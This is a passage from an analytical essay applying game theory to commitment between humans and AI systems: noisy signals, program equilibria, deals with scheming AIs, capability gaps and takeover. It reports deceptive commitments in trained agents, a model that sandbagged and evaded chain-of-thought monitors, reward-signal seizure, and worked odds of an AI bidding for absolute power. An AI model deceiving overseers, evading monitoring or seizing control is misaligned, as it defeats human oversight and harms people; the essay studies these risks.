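Leaving out the questions can make learning fail, even though the best commitment stays the same. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard kinds of algorithm can fail to find the leader's best policy when the follower responds immediately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the follower cooperates because the leader threatens to retaliate. But if the follower always cooperates, the leader never retaliates and so never learns what the threat is worth. With the questions included, their method reached or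 nearly reached the best possible payoff in twelve repeated games.

They also trained agents to trade in a two-player version of the video game *Space Invaders*. One player receives bullets and can sell them to the other, who earns ten times as much for each alien shot. When the seller leads, it charges nearly everything a bullet is worth to the buyer. When the buyer leads, it refuses to pay much more than a bullet is worth to the seller. Whichever player leads takes nearly all the gains from trade, although the bullets and the players' abilities are the same in both cases.

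The method works only if the leader acts the same way in the real game as it did when answering questions, a condition that Gerstgrasser and Parkes call leader invariance. They removed this condition by giving the leader a signal that distinguished the questions from the real game. The leader learned to answer the questions as if it were playing tit-for-tat, which led the follower to cooperate, and then defected in every round of the real game. Its reward was higher than any real commitment would have given it, because the follower was responding to a policy that the leader did not follow.

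## What limits commitment by AI systems and by humans

An AI that can commit to restraint loses nothing by having the option to seize control. But an apparent commitment may be worthless, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes showed by training a leader to answer questions as if it would play tit-for-tat and then defect. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the point that a commitment benefits a player only if the player can't reverse it and the rival reliably learns of it. A player also gains little by committing after its rival has already done so.

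### Commitments that people see imperfectly

Suppose the AI in the trust game can either bind itself to restraint or stay free, and that if it stays free and is trusted, it seizes control. The human observes the AI's choice with a small chance of error. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first mover's advantage.

If the human is certain that the AI has bound itself, the human will dismiss any contrary signal as a mistake and trust the AI. But an AI that will be trusted regardless does better by staying free, so restraint can't be part of an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the only such equilibrium, the AI stays free and the human ignores the signal and restricts the AI. Huck and Müller give the general result that if the follower always has a single best response, the noisy game has the same pure-strategy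 equilibria as the game in which both players move at once.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's best outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger reached a similar conclusion for any number of players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996). Except in games with coincidental payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives when a little noise is added.

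The trust game has a mixed equilibrium of this kind. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the AI binds itself 98% of the time. The human trusts it after a good signal and about half the time after a bad one. A bad signal then has a one-third chance of being wrong, which leaves the human indifferent between trusting the AI and not trusting it. The AI gets 2.99, almost the 3 it would get without noise. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, the AI gets 2.88, but the human gets only 2.45 because the AI binds itself less often. If the signal is wrong more than a third of the time, the human never trusts the AI in any equilibrium.

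Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, who played a game based on competition between two firms. In each of the first three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose the commitment that Bagwell's argument rules out rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. These results favour van Damme and Hurkens's prediction, but the students knew the exact error rate and learned the truth after every round, advantages that people overseeing an AI would not have.

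Checking a commitment may also reduce the follower's payoff. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, a small reduction has the same effect on equilibrium payoffs as making the leader's move invisible, because a follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to check. Random inspections can avoid this problem in the trust game. If a perfect inspection lowers the human's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the human inspects half the time and otherwise trusts blindly, while the AI binds itself 90% of the time. The AI gets 3 and the human 2.7. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, similarly finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

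### Programs that read each other

Seeing another player's commitment is of little use if that player can still back out. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) removes this problem by having each player submit a program that a computer then runs. Each program can read the other before choosing an action.

Suppose each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both players cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium without repeated play or a court to enforce it.

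A player's threat point is the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves when everyone else tries to minimize it. Tennenholtz proves a much more general result: if the players can reach an outcome with their mixed strategies, and it gives each of them at least their threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it. The programs include a punishment for any player who submits a different one. But mutual defection also meets these conditions, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

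*Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea back to a 1988 paper by Howard. Comparing texts is fragile, because an extra space in one program is enough to make the other defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) looks for more robust programs, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that simulate their opponents instead. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. They also need a way to stop, such as occasionally cooperating without simulating the opponent, or they would simulate each other forever.

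### Checking a neural network's promise

In the trust game, only the AI is a program, so the human has to read it. A neural network's program consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights. Two sets of weights are easy to compare, so an inspector with access could confirm that a company is running the network it tested, and two copies of a network could confirm that they are copies. But Tennenholtz's comparison is enough only because the programmer knows what the matching program does. A human who has matched the weights still doesn't know how the network will behave in situations nobody has tested.

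A human could check a network's commitment to restraint only if the network that runs later were the one people inspected, with no retraining or new instructions that change its behaviour. The check would also have to cover the situations in which seizing control would help the network achieve its goals, including those in which it can detect that testing has ended. The commitment would also have to apply to any copies the network makes and any other systems it directs.

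Behavioural tests can do some of this if they resemble the real situation. The human in the trust game accepts up to a 2/3 probability of seizure, so three clean tests are enough to rule out a higher probability with 95% confidence. If seizure gave the human a payoff of −1,000 instead of 0, the acceptable probability would fall to about 0.2%, and the human would need about 1,500 clean tests. No number of clean tests is enough if the AI can recognise the tests.

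Developers also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned overall, and saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The evasions show that an innocent chain of thought is weak evidence that a promise is sincere, though not that Astra would break one, since they came largely from tests that told it to evade. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

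Later models may be even harder to check. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

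### Racing to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier described a danger that arises even when commitments are perfectly credible. Kokotajlo considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they threaten anyone who is likely to give in. Each of two such agents therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. An agent loses this race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment comes first by the clock.

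In Chicken, giving both drivers the ability to commit can leave both worse off. Suppose the payoffs are the same as earlier and each driver decides secretly, before the start, whether to tear off the steering wheel. If only one does, the other sees this during the drive and swerves. If neither does, they play the ordinary game. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver tears off the wheel about 11% of the time. The chance of a crash is about 2%, compared with 1% when the wheels can't come off, and each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. If only one driver could tear off the wheel, that driver would gain.

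In Kokotajlo's example for AI, two systems each commit early to punishing bullies. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are formulas for a fair division, but they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI might fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought long enough to notice the problem. In response to the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people, he says that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, could prove more easily that it had done so, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is large.

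Players may also have reasons to wait before committing. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) models players who can either commit early and force the other to respond, or move late and respond themselves. In matching pennies, for example, the second mover has the advantage, so neither player would race to go first. Where there is a risk of a race, both sides could agree to a delay during which each can see the other's proposed commitments and withdraw only its own before any become binding. However, the deadline could start another race.

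Humans can make commitments before AI systems can, because an AI trained on human writing learns about human laws and policies before it can commit to anything. On Kokotajlo's account, the AI therefore has to adapt to human commitments. It could avoid this by becoming "updateless", which means following whatever policy would have looked best before it learned what others had committed to. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once, and thinks such an AI has a strong incentive to become updateless early.

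### Laws and contracts as human commitments

An AI can read a law, but a legislature can repeal it. A rule that people will shut down any AI that attacks them is also weak because a successful attack may leave nobody to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that threats of punishment do little to deter an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's. Such an AI already expects the owner to switch it off or retrain it, so punishment would leave it little worse off.

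They briefly mention a threat that could outlast its makers, an automatic system that destroys resources the AI wants if the AI takes over. In the trust game, if this system worked with probability w, seizing control would be worth 5(1 − w) to the AI. Restraint would be better for the AI for any w above 0.4, and the human could then safely trust it. The human gets 0 after a seizure anyway, so carrying out the threat does the human no further harm in this model, but a false alarm would do a great deal of harm.

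Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein have more confidence in rewards. They model relations between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if both remain peaceful. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets 0. A legal right not to be deleted could raise the payoff of an AI that submits to exploitation from 0 to 1,500, leaving humans with 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight. But if attacking alone is worth only 3,999, no such transfer works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey. That leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving a peaceful AI alone.

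Such a right is also hard to trust, because humans have to keep honouring it and every gain to the AI is a loss to them. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have the motive for preventive action. A contract in which both sides agree not to attack would fail because the side that lost a conflict would have no court to go to.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes contracts as conditional commitments, where each party's commitment depends on the other's, much as in Tennenholtz's programs. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking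 alone.

That calculation values later trades as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only for extremely patient players. With a discount factor of γ per trade, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough.

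Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because the game with trade is a stag hunt. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 5,001, the threshold is 99.9%. They argue that granting AI systems rights could itself build this confidence by showing that humans expect to gain more from trade than from conflict.

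They would withhold some rights for the same reason. A right to privacy would let an AI develop new capabilities unseen, and rights to improve or copy itself could change the balance of power too quickly for either side to rely on earlier bargains. The scheme also requires that humans still have something AI systems want to buy.

### Deals that don't need new laws

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), a forum post, offers a way to make deals with AI systems before any legislature recognises AI rights. It concerns systems that may have bad goals but aren't yet powerful enough to take over. A company signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. These people publicly recommend that the AI work for the company, and the company pays them later if the AI has behaved well and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also makes the AI a legally unenforceable promise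 to spend the money as it asks. The AI has to trust these people, and trust the courts to protect their rights, but it doesn't have to trust the company. A similar 2025 proposal, *Making deals with early schemers* by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, includes a version that uses a chartered trust.

In the trust game, the AI needs an extra 2 to do as well from restraint as from seizing control. The human gains exactly 2 by trusting a restrained AI instead of restricting it, so the human can pay that much without ending up worse off. If the AI thinks it has only a half chance of being paid, the promised payment must be worth 4 to it. The human can still give up only 2, so the deal fails unless the AI values the payment at least twice as much as the human does. Doubt about payment therefore rules out many deals that would otherwise benefit both sides.

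Commenters on the post noted that the AI has good reason to doubt the contract, because a developer controls what the AI sees and could fake it. The post's author admits having no clever solution, but suggests that faking is harder if the AI can move freely around the internet. Another commenter points out that this freedom also makes the AI harder to monitor, so humans would have more trouble checking that the AI is keeping its side of the contract.

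Another objection is that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. The author replies that the proposal is for weaker systems, for which a believable payment could make keeping the deal the better option. Other commenters worry that normalizing such deals would encourage blackmail or reward the systems best at manipulating people. One wants to delay payment until society can reliably detect rogue AI systems, which is safer for humans but requires the AI to trust a promise with no fixed date.

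### Giving up an option or promising not to use it

Instead of making a believable promise, an AI could give up the dangerous option, as a rising state may give up sources of strength to avoid an attack. But dangerous abilities often have good uses. Suppose the access an AI would need to seize control also lets it do extra work, which raises each side's payoff from 3 to 4 when the human trusts the AI and the AI shows restraint. If the AI visibly gives up this access, each side gets 3. If it keeps the access and promises restraint, the payoffs depend on how often the human misreads whether the promise is binding. The table uses the mixed equilibrium described above.

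| Chance of misreading the promise | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 3.96 | 3.45 |
| 10% | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 3.77 | 2.29 |
| 40% | 3.00 | 1.33 |

The AI would rather promise than give up its access as long as the error rate is below 40%. The human prefers the promise only if the rate is below 10%. Between 10% and 40%, the AI would offer a promise, but the human would do better to insist that it give up its access.

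The comparison assumes that the human can be sure the option is gone. That is plausible for access to a laboratory or a bank account, because people can revoke the access and check that it no longer works. It is much less plausible for a skill such as breaking into computers, because an AI that can underperform in tests without being detected, as Astra could, can appear to lack a skill it still has.

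## What changes when one player is far more capable

An AI that can hide its skills from the people testing it is ahead of them in one respect, but an AI might be far ahead in every respect. In the trust game, the human works out what the AI would do and acts first. A defender of the lone-agent argument could say that people would manage this only against an AI of roughly their own ability. On this view, a much more capable AI would already have learned to predict people's habits and procedures. It could then treat people as part of its environment, like the guard at the far wing, and having more options would never hurt it.

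### Exploiting fixed behaviour

Rock-paper-scissors gives this idea some support. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In equilibrium both players choose all three moves equally often, and each averages 0. Now suppose that one player has a habit of playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper earns

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.25

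per round, while rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25. An opponent who knows the habit plays paper every time and is 250 points ahead, on average, after 1,000 rounds.

This works only while the habit lasts. A player who noticed the constant paper would switch to scissors and win every round. The stronger player therefore needs to be so much more capable that the weaker one can't adapt. Game theorists have worked out how large that gap must be in a simple model of limited ability.

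*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) models two players who repeatedly play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one wins the other loses. Each player chooses, possibly at random, a finite automaton up to some maximum size and receives its long-run average payoff. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the rival's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states.

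In matching pennies, a player with n states can defend themselves by tossing a coin n times in advance and playing the results over and over. Ben-Porath proves that if a rival's number of states is polynomial in n, such as n³, the rival's advantage shrinks to zero as n grows.

A calculation with 1,000 states for one player and a million for the rival shows why. Each time the sequence starts again, the rival's machine is in one of its million states, and from each state it makes a series of 1,000 guesses. The chance that a given series is right at least 60% of the time is less than three in a billion, so the chance that any of the million reaches 60% is below 0.3%. If none does, the rival earns less than 0.2 per round, despite having a thousand times as many states.

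Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* explains how an exponentially larger machine can break the defence. The larger machine guesses the weaker machine's next n moves and plays the best reply to each. It repeats this cycle if the guesses are right and tries another series if one is wrong. In matching pennies this takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ states, and the weaker player eventually loses nearly every round. For n = 100, 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, while n³ is a million. According to Ben-Porath, Lehrer found much the same when he limited how many past rounds each player could remember.

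In rock-paper-scissors, a player can defend against a more capable opponent only by randomising well. Someone who favours rock lacks this defence, and even a machine with a single state, "play paper", can exploit them. How large a capability gap an AI would need to exploit people therefore depends heavily on how predictable they are.

How much greater capability helps also depends on the game. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang study how long an unlimited player needs to learn how to play against an unknown automaton with n states. In matching pennies, the number of rounds is at most a polynomial in n. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it can be exponential, because the automaton can act as a combination lock. It defects until the other player makes a secret series of n − 1 moves, then cooperates for as long as that player defects. With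 their payoffs, the other player gets at most 1 per round before finding the series and 4 per round afterwards. For any search strategy, there is some series that the player won't find in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. A lock with 31 states can therefore keep even an unlimited player from the higher payoff for more than a billion rounds.

The lock works because the automaton's move changes the best payoff available to the other player, from 1 when it defects to 4 when it cooperates. In matching pennies the best available payoff is 1 whatever the automaton does, so the automaton has no higher payoff to withhold. Fortnow and Whang also construct a prisoner's dilemma opponent that needs little computing power to run but that no computer program can learn to play well against. There is an ideal reply to this opponent, but no program gets within 0.9 per round of what it earns. For matching pennies, they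 prove that a single program can play optimally against every opponent that needs little computing power.

### The tyranny of the weak

A player who learns the other side's fixed behaviour and makes the best reply to it acts as the follower in a Stackelberg game. If the weaker side chose its behaviour with that reply in mind, it acts as the leader.

Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), study a repeated game between a perfectly rational player and one limited to a finite automaton. They require the automaton to be connected, meaning it can get from any state to any other. This rules out what Fortnow and Whang call "vengeful" strategies, which might punish a player forever for one early move, making experimentation dangerous. Gilboa and Samet prove that the rational player then has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever automaton the other player picks.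 They also show that the weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger one, an effect they call the tyranny of the weak.

A machine with four states can do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though this example is not theirs. As before, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

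| State | Machine's move | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | defect | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | defect | 1 | 3 |

A player who always cooperates gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5, while the machine averages 4. A player who defects whenever the machine cooperates gets 5 for that round, but then has to cooperate through two rounds of punishment to get back to the start, and averages 1.25. A player who always defects averages 1. So a perfectly rational player who has learned how the machine works will always cooperate and accept 1.5, although mutual cooperation would have given each side 3. Being more intelligent doesn't help the player, because there is no better reply.

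The rational player would do better if whoever chose the machine had expected a refusal. But a player known to always make the best reply can't credibly threaten to refuse when refusing would leave it worse off.

Blackmail of this kind works only if the players have some interest in common. Gilboa and Samet prove that in a zero-sum game, the rational player can limit any finite automaton to the payoff the automaton could guarantee itself anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better by avoiding endless mutual defection, and the automaton's strategy exploits this to secure the outcome that favors it.

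Political scientist Steven Brams (1983) found a similar problem for a player who can foresee the other's choice. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his book *Superior Beings*, a person plays Chicken against an omniscient being. If the person knows that the being is omniscient, the person drives straight ahead. The being foresees this and swerves to avoid a crash. With the payoffs used earlier, the person gets 1 and the being gets −1, whereas two ordinary drivers in the mixed equilibrium would each expect −0.1. Foresight lowers the being's payoff by 0.9, but only because the other driver knows about it.

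The paradox isn't very common among the 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two choices and strictly rank the four outcomes. Brams finds that in six of them, including Chicken, the being's omniscience, if the opponent knows of it, gives the opponent their best outcome and the being an inferior one. In two more, the opponent also does better than the being, though both would prefer another outcome they can't reach.

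Brams proposes resolving the paradox by letting the players keep moving and countermoving after their initial choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. The disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem to, because it comes down to which rules the players are under. An AI that can foresee what people will do, but can't bind itself before they act, is in the omniscient being's position. If it can bind itself first and people find out in time, it can take the leader's place, but that requires the ability to commit rather than to predict.

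### Fixed by design and fixed by inability

The player who favours rock and the machine with four states both behave in a fixed way, but the player loses by it and the machine gains. The player is unable to adapt, while somebody chose the machine's behaviour for the reply it would provoke. Ben-Porath suggests interpreting automata like the machine, as limited devices, such as computers, that players of unlimited ability use to carry out their strategies.

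A player's limitations alone don't give her the leader's place. Monte (2014), in *Incentive constraints in games with bounded memory*, replaces the automaton with a player who has a poor memory but always does what seems best given what she believes has happened. In the repeated coordination game he analyses, the tyranny of the weak disappears because this player reconsiders at every step and, unlike an automaton, won't stick to a program when doing so lowers her payoff.

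A player that is unable to change its behaviour can still win by luck. A commenter on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a rock resting on the accelerator beats any intelligent opponent at Chicken. The rock wins because it happens to keep the car going straight, and it would lose every time if it were on the brake instead.

In the trust game, the outcome also depends on which fixed rule people follow. People who trust every AI out of habit, like Harris and Suo's frozen human, get 0 from one that can seize control. If people instead restrict every AI that can seize control and trust every AI that can't, then, as before, an AI that can visibly give up the means to seize control does best to do so, and both sides get 3. People need some foresight to choose this rule, but hardly any to follow it. They also have to be able to see whether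 the means are really gone, which a more capable AI might make difficult.

People who can't predict the AI at all can still secure a payoff of 1 by restricting it. Neyman derives a similar lower bound on a weaker player's payoff in repeated games between automata. In equilibrium, the player gets at least approximately what it could guarantee itself by randomising, unless the other players' machines are exponentially larger than its own.

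### How much an extra option can cost

A capability gap therefore doesn't by itself turn a game back into a decision problem. The game would become one if people couldn't affect how well the AI does. People's leverage over an AI's action is the most their responses can change the AI's payoff while that action stays the same. An action can be a whole plan, such as "show restraint if trusted".

Suppose that people have leverage of at most ε over every action on the AI's old menu, A, and that the AI now gets a larger menu, B. It may randomise on either. Write u(x, y) for its payoff when it does x and people respond with y. The maxmin value of a menu is the most that the AI can guarantee itself from that menu, however people respond:

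m(A) = max over x in A of [min over y of u(x, y)].

Let v(A) and v(B) be the AI's payoffs in any equilibrium with the old menu and any equilibrium with the new one. Then

v(B) ≥ m(B) ≥ m(A) ≥ v(A) − ε.

In equilibrium the AI does at least as well as it could by switching to the plan that guarantees it m(B), so v(B) ≥ m(B). The larger-menu argument gives m(B) ≥ m(A), because every guarantee available on the old menu is still available on the new one. In the old equilibrium the AI got v(A). If it does the same thing and people respond in the way that is worst for it, it loses at most ε, so m(A) ≥ v(A) − ε.

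An extra option therefore makes the AI worse off by at most ε. The proof holds whether people are clever or stupid, even if they respond to the menu rather than to what the AI does, and even if the players end up in a worse equilibrium than before. It requires that the range of responses includes everything people might do on either menu, and that the new option doesn't change what an old action yields against a given response.

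In the trust game, the AI's loss equals the limit. An AI that can only show restraint gets 3 if the human trusts it and 1 if the human restricts it, so the human's leverage over restraint is 2. If the AI gains the option to seize control, the human restricts it, and its payoff falls from 3 to 1, a loss of 2. Seizing control yields 5 if the human trusts the AI and 1 if the human restricts it, so the human's leverage over that option is 4, but the limit doesn't depend on that leverage. If a restricted AI could still get 2.5, the leverage over restraint would be 0.5. The human would still restrict an AI that could seize control, but gaining that option would lower the AI's payoff by only 0.5.

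The loss from gaining an option is often smaller than the bound. In the stag hunt, Column has leverage of 3 over a Row who can only hunt stag, since stag yields either 4 or 1. Row loses at most 1 by getting the hare snares back, because hare guarantees 3. In a two-player zero-sum game, an extra option never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff, however much leverage the other side has, because that payoff equals the player's maxmin value, which extra options can't reduce. The losses in this reference all come from games in which the two sides had something to gain from each other.

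The bound holds for each goal, so it also applies to POWER, which averages over goals. In the earlier example, an AI with two harmless outcomes gains access to a harmful one, and the human then confines it to one of the harmless two. For a given goal, the human's leverage over the AI's original plan is the difference between the AI's rewards for the two harmless outcomes. This difference averages 1/3 across goals, so the AI's POWER could fall by up to 1/3. It falls by only 1/6 because the human doesn't know the AI's goal and, for half of the possible goals, confines the AI to the harmless outcome it prefers.

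People may also fail to use their leverage because they never learn that an AI has gained an option. In that case they don't respond, and the AI loses nothing. A large capability gap might make this more common. But, as with the secret options discussed earlier, people who merely suspect hidden abilities may restrict every AI.

When an agent has a long future, leverage has to be measured over all of it, because one irreversible act can matter more than many small interventions. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 per round with a discount factor of 0.99, so its total discounted reward is 100. If people can change each round's reward by at most 0.01 and can affect nothing else, their leverage is 1. If they instead have a single chance to shut the AI down permanently, with a 50% chance of success, their leverage is 50.

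### When the lone-agent results return

A similar argument shows when an extra option is sure to be worth having. Let b be the new action, and let g be what the AI would gain by taking it if people went on behaving as before. Whatever people do instead, they can lower the payoff from b by at most their leverage over b. So

v(B) − v(A) ≥ g − (leverage over b).

If the direct gain exceeds the leverage over the new action, the AI gains overall. In the trust game, g is 5 − 3 = 2 and the leverage over seizing control is 4, so the formula allows a loss of up to 2, and the AI does lose 2. Now suppose the AI becomes powerful enough to seize control even when restricted, and gets 4 by doing so. The leverage falls to 1, and the option is worth at least 1 to the AI, so restricting the AI no longer deters it from acquiring the option.

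Low leverage also restores the comparisons of POWER. If people have leverage of at most ε over everything the AI could do, its equilibrium payoff for every goal is within ε of what a lone agent would get against any fixed human behaviour, so its POWER is also within ε of the lone agent's. In the earlier examples, a choice between two lasting outcomes gave a POWER of 2/3 and a single outcome gave 1/2. Human responses can shift each figure by at most ε, so the choice between two outcomes is guaranteed to keep the higher POWER if ε is below 1/12. For three outcomes, with a POWER of 3/4, to be guaranteed to keep more POWER than two, ε must be below 1/24. As ε approaches 0, every difference in POWER that the single-agent theorems imply eventually returns, starting with the largest.

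None of these formulas contains a term for intelligence. Making the AI in the trust game far better at predicting the human changes nothing if a restricted AI still gets a payoff of 1. Greater intelligence matters when it changes the payoffs, for example by letting the AI do almost as well with the restriction as without it, or avoid the restriction altogether. If people could do nothing to help or hinder an AI, it would be just as close to being a lone decision-maker even if it were no cleverer than a person.

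## Whether humans would be mere environment for a superhuman AI

Whether people would be mere environment for a superhuman AI depends on what they could still do to it. Some researchers expect its intelligence to give it so much power that shutdown, sabotage and refusal would no longer work. Others point out that an AI would need a lot from people before it became that powerful, and that rival AIs might still resist it afterwards.

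### An AI that nobody can stop

The usual terms come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for an AI to take complete control of the world. An AI that did so would create a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. It would then satisfy the fixed-environment assumption almost by definition, because no response from humans or anyone else could change its payoff much.

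These terms describe a position without explaining how an AI would reach it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) offer an explanation in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, where they consider an AI that people train by sending it rewards when something about the world satisfies them. The AI may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies them, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of the reward signal. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for growing food.

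People lose this competition because the paper assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one "in a game if winning is possible", as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* words it. The article adds that beating such an AI would be no easier than winning at Go against AlphaGo, a program that defeated the world's best players.

Cohen defends the assumption in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He gives only a 5% chance that it fails for even one in a hundred of the extremely advanced agents that incautious developers might run, and he says his figures are biased towards optimism. By "sufficiently advanced" he means capable of taking over the world, which includes withstanding every attempt to shut it off. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence,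 except by helping to create something more advanced. This definition makes the assumption hardly controversial, because an AI that can take over the world can beat the people in it, so the dispute is over whether anyone will build such an AI.

The comparison with Go leaves out most of what people could do, such as cutting off an AI's electricity or refusing to run it. Go is also zero-sum, and extra options can't hurt a player in a two-player zero-sum game. So if an AI and humanity were competing for the same energy and had nothing to gain from each other, the AI would do well to keep its options open even if people responded brilliantly. This argument for power-seeking assumes that people have nothing to offer the AI, but it doesn't assume that they are mere environment.

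### Human reaction times

Harris and Suo held the human fixed in their experiments because people would seem static to a fast-learning AI. People do react slowly. In September 2026, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes to unauthorized behaviour by a model in training, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model can take many actions in that time, and nobody was responding to them until the alert.

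However, people can be treated as fixed only relative to plans that finish before they can react. A plan that requires new power stations or chip factories takes years, during which people can respond many times. They can also decide on a response in advance and have a machine carry it out. OpenAI has since introduced a system that stops a research job at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

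### The temptation of absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do better, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in their value. So although not every pair of situations can be ranked by power, he thinks instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about AI systems with a realistic chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about systems in a "complex multipolar world" like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for such control, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

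Tarsney leaves open how often an agent with random goals would bid for power if it might fail. A small calculation, which isn't his, gives an idea. Suppose each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are so many outcomes that the best is worth almost exactly 1. A bid for absolute power succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the agent gets some particular outcome worth f. If the agent doesn't bid, it can choose among k other outcomes. It bids when

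p × 1 + (1 − p) × f > the best of the k outcomes,

and the share of random goals for which this is true is

(1 − p^(k+1)) / ((k + 1)(1 − p)).

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Share that bid if not bidding leaves one outcome | Share that bid if not bidding leaves a choice of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 65% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 96% |

An agent that is almost sure to succeed nearly always bids for power, whatever its alternatives. If it has an even chance of success, the prediction depends on how many outcomes it could choose from without bidding. Three-quarters of agents bid when there is only one such outcome, but only a fifth do when there are nine.

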